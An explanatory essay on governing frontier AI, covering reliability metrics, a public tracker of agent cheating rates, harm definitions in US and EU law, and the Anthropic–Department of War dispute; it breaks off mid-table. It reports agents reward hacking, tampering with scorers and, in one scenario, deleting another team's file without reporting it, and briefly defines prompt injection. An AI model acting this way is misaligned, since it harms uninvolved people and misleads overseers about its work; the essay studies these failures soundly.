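# Governing powerful AI: who may build it, on what conditions, and who judges it reliable

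## What testing can settle and what it leaves to governance

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and agreements that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, on what conditions, and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own, calling tools and changing files.

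Legislators need to know what a company's AI model does before they can say what the company must prevent, and a large research field now tests for this. Its results are mostly failure rates. Someone still has to decide what rate is too high and who is liable for the failures, and engineers have no special authority on either question.

### From chips to customers

The organisation that trains a frontier model, called its developer, needs many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres for weeks or months. Few companies can design or manufacture these chips, and they are physical goods that have to be shipped across borders. A government that wants a say in who trains which models can therefore start with export controls on chips.

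Training has two broad phases. In the first, the developer has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make its predictions slightly better. In the second phase, the developer makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, gives regulators a rough measure of the scale of training. A rule can require developers to report any training run above a certain number of operations, or to ask permission before starting it.

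Training produces a file of weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model. The developer's own staff usually do so first. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card for two OpenAI models of November 2026 (a system card is the developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards), with a section on internal deployment alongside those on biological and cyber threats. A law that applies only from the day of release does not cover internal use before release, when the model may already be writing the company's code.

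Release takes two main forms. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. No later rule can recall the copies of such an open-weight model, so any condition on it has to take effect before publication. Restricted access is a middle option, in which a developer gives a few trusted partners access before the public or instead of it.

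### Reliable and still unsafe

Engineers had a settled meaning for reliability long before anyone applied the word to AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, uses the definition from an international standard. Under that definition, a reliable item does what is required of it "without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions. The software-quality standard *ISO 25010* has nearly the same definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards quotes a third standard, on AI terminology, which defines reliability simply as "consistent intended behaviour and results".

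Each definition, whether it uses the word "required", "specified" or "intended", presupposes that someone has already written down what the system is for. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) turns this into a working rule that any claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. That evidence goes out of date when the model, its tools or its instructions change.

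Safety is a different property from reliability. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents involving software for some forty years, defines safety in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* as the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she gives the example of a gun that is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. If someone fires the same gun in a crowded shopping mall, it works just as well but is dangerous because of its surroundings.

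The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a less artificial case. As the spacecraft came down, its landing legs unfolded and produced a burst of spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software, following its specification, treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early, causing the craft to crash. The legs and software had both met their requirements, but the designers had failed to think through how the two would interact. Making either part more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

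Reliability and safety can even conflict. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater. A human operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

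*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the argument to AI. Reliability can be a property of a model studied in isolation, but safety depends on the wider system of people, institutions and machines in which the model operates. The paper's example of reliability without safety is increasingly accurate facial recognition. Even if such a system matches faces well, whether it harms anyone depends on who uses it and for what.

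A reliability engineer might answer that the remedy is a better specification. Pan and colleagues, for example, define failure to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as well as wrong answers, and they count it as a success when a system that lacks grounds for a conclusion stops and refers the matter to a person. This closes much of the gap, but the difficulty then lies in writing the specification. Leveson traces virtually every software accident she has examined to how the specification was written. She writes that testing can show that software conforms to its requirements but not whether the requirements are any good.

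### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the engineering notion of reliability concrete for AI agents. It surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and draws from it four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It then defines twelve metrics based on these dimensions.

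To measure consistency, they ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because they want to separate reliability from ability. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools break down, data fields change their names or the user words the request differently. Predictability depends on whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the breach is. They leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

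They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, as the researchers say, and the newest models in the sample date from mid-2026, before the GPT-6 generation. Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for agents that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether somebody can stop or reverse a failure, and governability is whether somebody can audit and constrain the system over time.

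### One number and what follows from it

Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public record of its test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the work. NIST explains that if a reinforcement learning task has a loophole that earns a high reward, the model may learn to exploit it.

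*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five runs of every variant. Tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent ought to respect, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose all count as cheating. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

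The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%.

Gray Swan defined what counts as a failure, fixed the conditions and tallied the results, which is what technical reliability research is meant to do. The results are useful to a buyer choosing between the top and the bottom of that list.

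A rate per run says little, though, until one knows how many runs there will be. If each run is independent of the others and the chance of cheating in one run is 0.8%, the chance of getting through 100 runs without a single case is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. The chance of at least one case is therefore about 55%. The same sum gives the following for other rates in the tracker:

| Rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
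|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 55% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 34% | 98% |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An office that gives its agents a hundred such tasks a day should expect even the best model to cheat on most days.

The 55% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Cheating rates may also differ widely between scenarios with the same overall average. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A firm using that model could see cheating in anywhere from none of its runs to a fifth of them, depending on how often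 its work resembled that one scenario. The 55% therefore illustrates how small rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

The measured cheating rate also depends on the test and on how cheating is detected. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read through what the model did, and it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

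### What remains to decide

Even if all of that were resolved and everyone agreed on 0.8%, someone would still have to decide whether that rate is good enough. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%" because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. That is sensible advice, but it is also a judgement about risk tolerance, or how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, and the 25 scenarios don't establish it. Someone also had to choose the target that US aviation regulators use, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. NIST's framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. According to NIST, analysis can reveal a trade-off between two goods, but which way to go depends on the values at stake.

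Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends largely on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable as an autonomous system whose work nobody checks. Similarly, a programmer who reads every change before accepting it can tolerate a 0.8% cheating rate more easily than a hospital that lets an agent alter prescriptions overnight.

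When the agent deleted the file, the user got the space they wanted, but the team that lost the file had never agreed to let an agent near it. A lower cheating rate would make such losses rarer, but courts and legislatures would still have to decide who should compensate for them. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the tribunal didn't need to know how often the chatbot was wrong.

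The tracker's leaders also change with the choice of test. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon gave way least often, in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. A government that made one of these benchmarks a condition of sale would therefore favour some companies over others. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the items private so that they do not leak into training data. That is a good reason, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario is fair. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) states that the company pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, which has its own models in the ranking. One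 of those models came last on prompt injection, at 94.3%, which shows no sign of favouritism, though that benchmark is not among the twelve. Whether such arrangements suffice, or the law should require official outside auditors, is a question for governance.

### Where the two kinds of work overlap

The division of labour is less clean than this example may suggest, and the overlap runs both ways.

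Some rules have little effect without engineering to enforce them. If a company forbids its agents to delete other teams' files, the ban is only about as reliable as the model's training. Pan and colleagues propose routing every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot switch off and that blocks whatever the task does not authorise. Such a checkpoint would have blocked the deletion in the shared storage area. They also propose a log that connects each action to the permissions in force and to any human intervention. Investigators can use that log to reconstruct what happened, and courts can use it as evidence when assigning blame. Legislators who know that these tools exist can write stricter rules than they could if they had to rely on good behaviour.

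Organisations make value judgements before anyone runs a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places these judgements at the planning stage, when an organisation decides which impacts to emphasise, whom to consult and how much risk to accept.

A safety score can contain a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. They weight low severity at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Under these weights, one high-severity violation, such as exposing private data, counts as much as four low-severity ones. The researchers call their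 choice of metrics subjective and invite others to choose differently, but a regulator who wrote the score into law would also adopt its weights.

Governments make choices of this kind too, and more openly. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A developer who follows the revised text may carefully measure everything it lists without being prompted by the text to look for misinformation.

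## Which harms the rules should prevent, and who chooses them

A law that requires developers to guard against harm has to define harm, and the definition determines what they must look for. American and European legislators define it very differently for much the same models. The American definition is a single event that kills or injures dozens of people or does a billion dollars of damage. The European definition sets no such numbers and includes damage to people's rights and to society.

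### Disasters in America, systemic risks in Europe

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, contains a definition of "catastrophic risk" that other American legislators have largely copied. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

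The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful military operation therefore falls outside the definition no matter how many people it kills.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold than California's law, at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor then negotiated an amendment, signed in March 2026, that brought the Act's definition of harm close to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

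A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would use almost the same definition nationally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the threshold is 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and the bill adds help with cyber weapons to the list of conduct.

The EU's AI Act is built around "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, quotes the legal definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or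 society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it.

| Text | How much harm | One incident? | What kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Yes | Nearly as in SB 53 |
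| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 50 or more killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion or more in property | Yes | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
| EU AI Act | "Significant impact", with no number | No | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks. It finds that they largely agree on what developers should do, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing risks, but differ on which risks the plan has to cover.

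### Five hundred deaths that do not count

Suppose 50 million people consult a chatbot about their health, and it is slightly too reassuring about symptoms that need a doctor. If this raises each user's risk of dying in a given year by one in 100,000, the chatbot causes about 500 deaths a year, ten times the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It still poses no catastrophic risk under that law, because the deaths come from separate conversations and bad medical advice is not on the law's list of conduct.

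Such a harm is also hard to detect. If 1% of the users would have died that year anyway, the expected number of deaths is 500,000, and the total would typically vary by about 700 in either direction by chance (the square root of 500,000). The extra 500 deaths would fall within that variation. Researchers might detect them by comparing users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, but a bereaved family would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death.

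If an AI sales agent cheats 20 million customers out of $60 each, the total loss is $1.2 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property as property and lists theft by false pretence among the crimes, so an unsupervised agent could meet the property and crime conditions. Whether the law covers the case would then depend on whether the same deception repeated 20 million times is a "single incident", a phrase the law does not define. A hiring model that turns away qualified applicants because of their race falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk however many people it rejects, because it kills nobody and damages no property.

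The European definition can cover the health chatbot, because it includes foreseeable harm to public health that spreads at scale. But it also requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Older and weaker chatbots also give bad medical advice, so a developer could argue that the risk does not come from those capabilities. The Code's reporting rules are less demanding on this point. Developers that sign the Code must report even a single death if their model was involved, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

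Good reasons support the American choice. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but it cannot foresee every employer who will use the model to screen job applications. A short list of extreme events also gives an inspector something definite to check. Other law already covers much of the rest, and according to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on those who deploy and use AI, and laws protecting minors. Relying on other law works best for harms with an identifiable victim and a known culprit, but does little for the 500 families.

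### Catastrophes first, or the harms already here

The narrow definitions reflect a view with prominent supporters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. California's legislators expressed a more modest version of this concern in the preamble to SB 53, citing AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

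Their best argument is that the usual remedies don't work for catastrophes. When a product harms people, societies usually compensate the victims and tighten the rules. But if an engineered pathogen killed millions, no company could afford to compensate for it, and the damage might be irreversible. Even a small probability of such an event therefore matters. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year, more than many familiar hazards cause.

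The arithmetic depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. This is one reason other researchers would start with harms they can already measure. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classified faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In *Harms of AI* (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that unregulated AI could do economic and political damage by displacing workers, worsening inequality and extending surveillance.

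In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future dangers, and pointed instead to exploited workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that focusing on damage by a future superintelligence shifts attention from the accountability of companies making decisions now. They also argued that present harms fall hardest on people with little say in how companies build AI, a disparity that a simple count of expected deaths leaves out.

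Some philosophers reject the choice between preventing catastrophe and preventing today's smaller harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which misinformation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure software each weaken institutions a little until an ordinary shock makes them collapse. If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has reason to worry about the smaller harms. But the accumulative scenario is hard to test, because nearly any social problem could count as an early stage of it.

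The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as an existential threat. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern. Public attention to one kind of harm therefore need not reduce attention to the other. Regulators may still have to divide their staff between the two, and anyone drafting a definition has to decide whether it covers the health chatbot.

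### The dispute over Europe's Code

The third draft of the EU's Code, published in March 2025, listed risks to fundamental rights and democracy in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Developers would have to assess a short list of selected risks but could choose whether to assess those in the appendix.

Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the European Commission's vice-president for technology that making the assessment of these risks "entirely voluntary" had never been the intention. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models fall under the strictest rules with a test for which risks developers must assess. High-impact capabilities are one ground for placing a model under those rules. Once a model is covered, they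 maintained, its developer must assess every risk to health, safety, security, rights and society.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a related criticism in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the drafters seemed to require that high-impact capabilities cause the risk, which is difficult to show for bias. *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), published by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, added that the draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information, and so gave developers no indication of where to start investigating.

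The Act's wording partly supports each side. The definition requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no further filter applies. Yet the same sentence lists fundamental rights, and the European Union's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes as examples of systemic risk. Those words would have little effect if the drafters' filter removed all such risks.

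The final Code, of July 2025, is a compromise. It names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or of powerful decision-makers. Risks to fundamental rights are not among the four, but they are one of five broad types that signatories must consider when they list further risks. The examples include risks to privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power. A developer therefore has to look for discrimination but has some freedom to conclude that it is not a systemic risk, whereas it must always treat the risk of biological attacks as systemic.

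IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act and signed the letter. He welcomed the provisions secured on fundamental rights but said the Code's credibility would depend on how firmly the Commission's AI Office enforced it. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS judged the final text a significant step forward.

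### Who could draw up the list

Benifei and colleagues also argued, citing the EU's highest court, that only legislators may settle the essential rules of a law, and that a code of practice cannot narrow what those legislators agreed. Unlike a parliament, expert drafters and standards committees have the time and knowledge to write hundreds of detailed provisions. But voters cannot remove these drafters and committees, and companies can usually afford to send more people to the meetings than charities can.

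Legislators have the authority to define these harms, but their definitions often come from bargaining. New York changed its threshold as part of an effort to match California's law. Once enacted, such thresholds can be hard to revisit. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds that determine which companies it covers, but would not give that official the same power over the 50-death threshold.

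Developers know most about what their models can do and can change their usage policies quickly. Even under SB 53, they choose the capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophe. But they have products to sell, and the public did not elect them. Security agencies have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, so their advice is valuable on a small number of threats. But they also buy AI, which gives them an interest in keeping the rules from covering their own uses. Courts are more independent than either, though judges can rule only on the cases and statutes before them.

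Another option is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. The researchers invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the adult population, to help write an alternative constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's.

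Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers looked for statements that appealed across groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a large majority could not simply outvote a minority. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other support scores 0.72, while one with 95% and 20% scores 0.19. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its content with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it did about as well as a comparison model in language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

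The experiment showed that ordinary people can produce principles that engineers can use, but it gave them much less power than the word "constitution" suggests. The participants were all American, and they discussed how a chatbot should behave rather than which harms the law should forbid. The researchers moderated the statements and rewrote the successful ones as training principles, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the outcome. It later adopted one of the ideas, a principle on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. In 2023, OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to try other forms of public input, on similar terms. A legislature that wanted a citizens' panel to matter would have to commit in advance to answering the panel's recommendations.

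Opinion polls reach more people, but in less depth. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. For biased decisions by AI, the figure was 55% in both groups. A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in spring 2025 that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. Still, they suggest that a panel of experts would choose a different list of harms from the public and would most likely omit job loss, which is also missing from the American definitions of catastrophic risk.

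### The Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) each claimed the right to decide which uses of Claude were too harmful. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

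That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

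Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This is partly a technical claim. Having trained the model, Anthropic has useful evidence for it, and the department could run its own tests. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". That is a judgement about what the law ought to be, on which an AI company has no special authority. The company can still decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

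The department's case starts from accountability. Voters choose a president, who appoints the officials in charge of the armed forces, and the law already limits what they may do. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, makes the practical argument that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but the armed forces face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will not refuse an order mid-operation.

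Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the sweeping measures of late February and early March unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company due process. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but said it could not punish the company across the government and among contractors whose business had nothing to do with the military. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had continued negotiating a contract with Anthropic.

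On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts applied different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington held that using training to build restrictions into Claude was manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive.

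The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Washington majority pointed to trained restrictions that had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. It inferred that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Lin had discussed one set of such refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security.

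Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The majority's reading has wide implications because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the department could cite almost any safeguard it dislikes, provided it also finds a risk to national security. In October, seventeen former security officials similarly warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

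For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling sets aside the broader ban. Neither court decided whether a model should help to watch Americans or select targets. Congress could settle that question for every supplier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave it open because both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

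On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 5 December.

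## How much risk to accept

A legislator who wants to prevent deaths from AI-assisted weapons still has to decide how small the chance of those deaths must be. Only a ban on the models would bring that chance close to zero, and the public would then lose whatever good the models do. Any other rule allows some risk, and the amount it allows is its risk tolerance, even if no one states a figure.

### Probability times severity

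Safety engineers commonly measure risk as expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. They distinguish the inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains afterwards. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The inherent risk is one expected death a year. If safeguards prevent nine in ten such disasters, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 10,000 and the residual risk is 0.1 expected deaths a year.

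A hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a thousand people causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does a hazard with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person. If every life counts equally, it seems a regulator should treat the two alike, because spending more per expected death on one than on the other would save fewer people on average. But a compensation fund can pay for one death every ten years or so, while a thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and bankrupt the company responsible.

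The two estimates also differ in how easily experience can correct them. Over 50 years the frequent accident should kill about five people, so regulators would notice if the estimate were badly wrong. The rare disaster has a 99.5% chance of not happening in that time. If its true probability were ten times higher, that chance would still be about 95%. Even a regulator who values every life equally therefore has reason to demand a wider safety margin against the disaster.

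### What developers state instead

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Developers have since published safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

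OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, has a level called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

Capability thresholds are practical because developers can test a model's abilities before release. They are a poor substitute for a stated risk level, however, because the danger also depends on who wants to do harm, whether they can get access to the model and how often the safeguards fail. Developers cannot test how many people will try to build a weapon with a model. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when nobody has tied them to a particular accident or attack. A company that installs a filter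 when a model reaches the High capability level accepts the remaining risk, often without estimating it.

A threshold's wording can also let a company decide for itself whether a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2026. Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that, if this wording was taken at face value, "many models already" gave such help. It called that reading too literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text.

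### Low marks for stating a tolerance

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published scores for twelve developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gives lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. The table shows some of the results.

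| Developer | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
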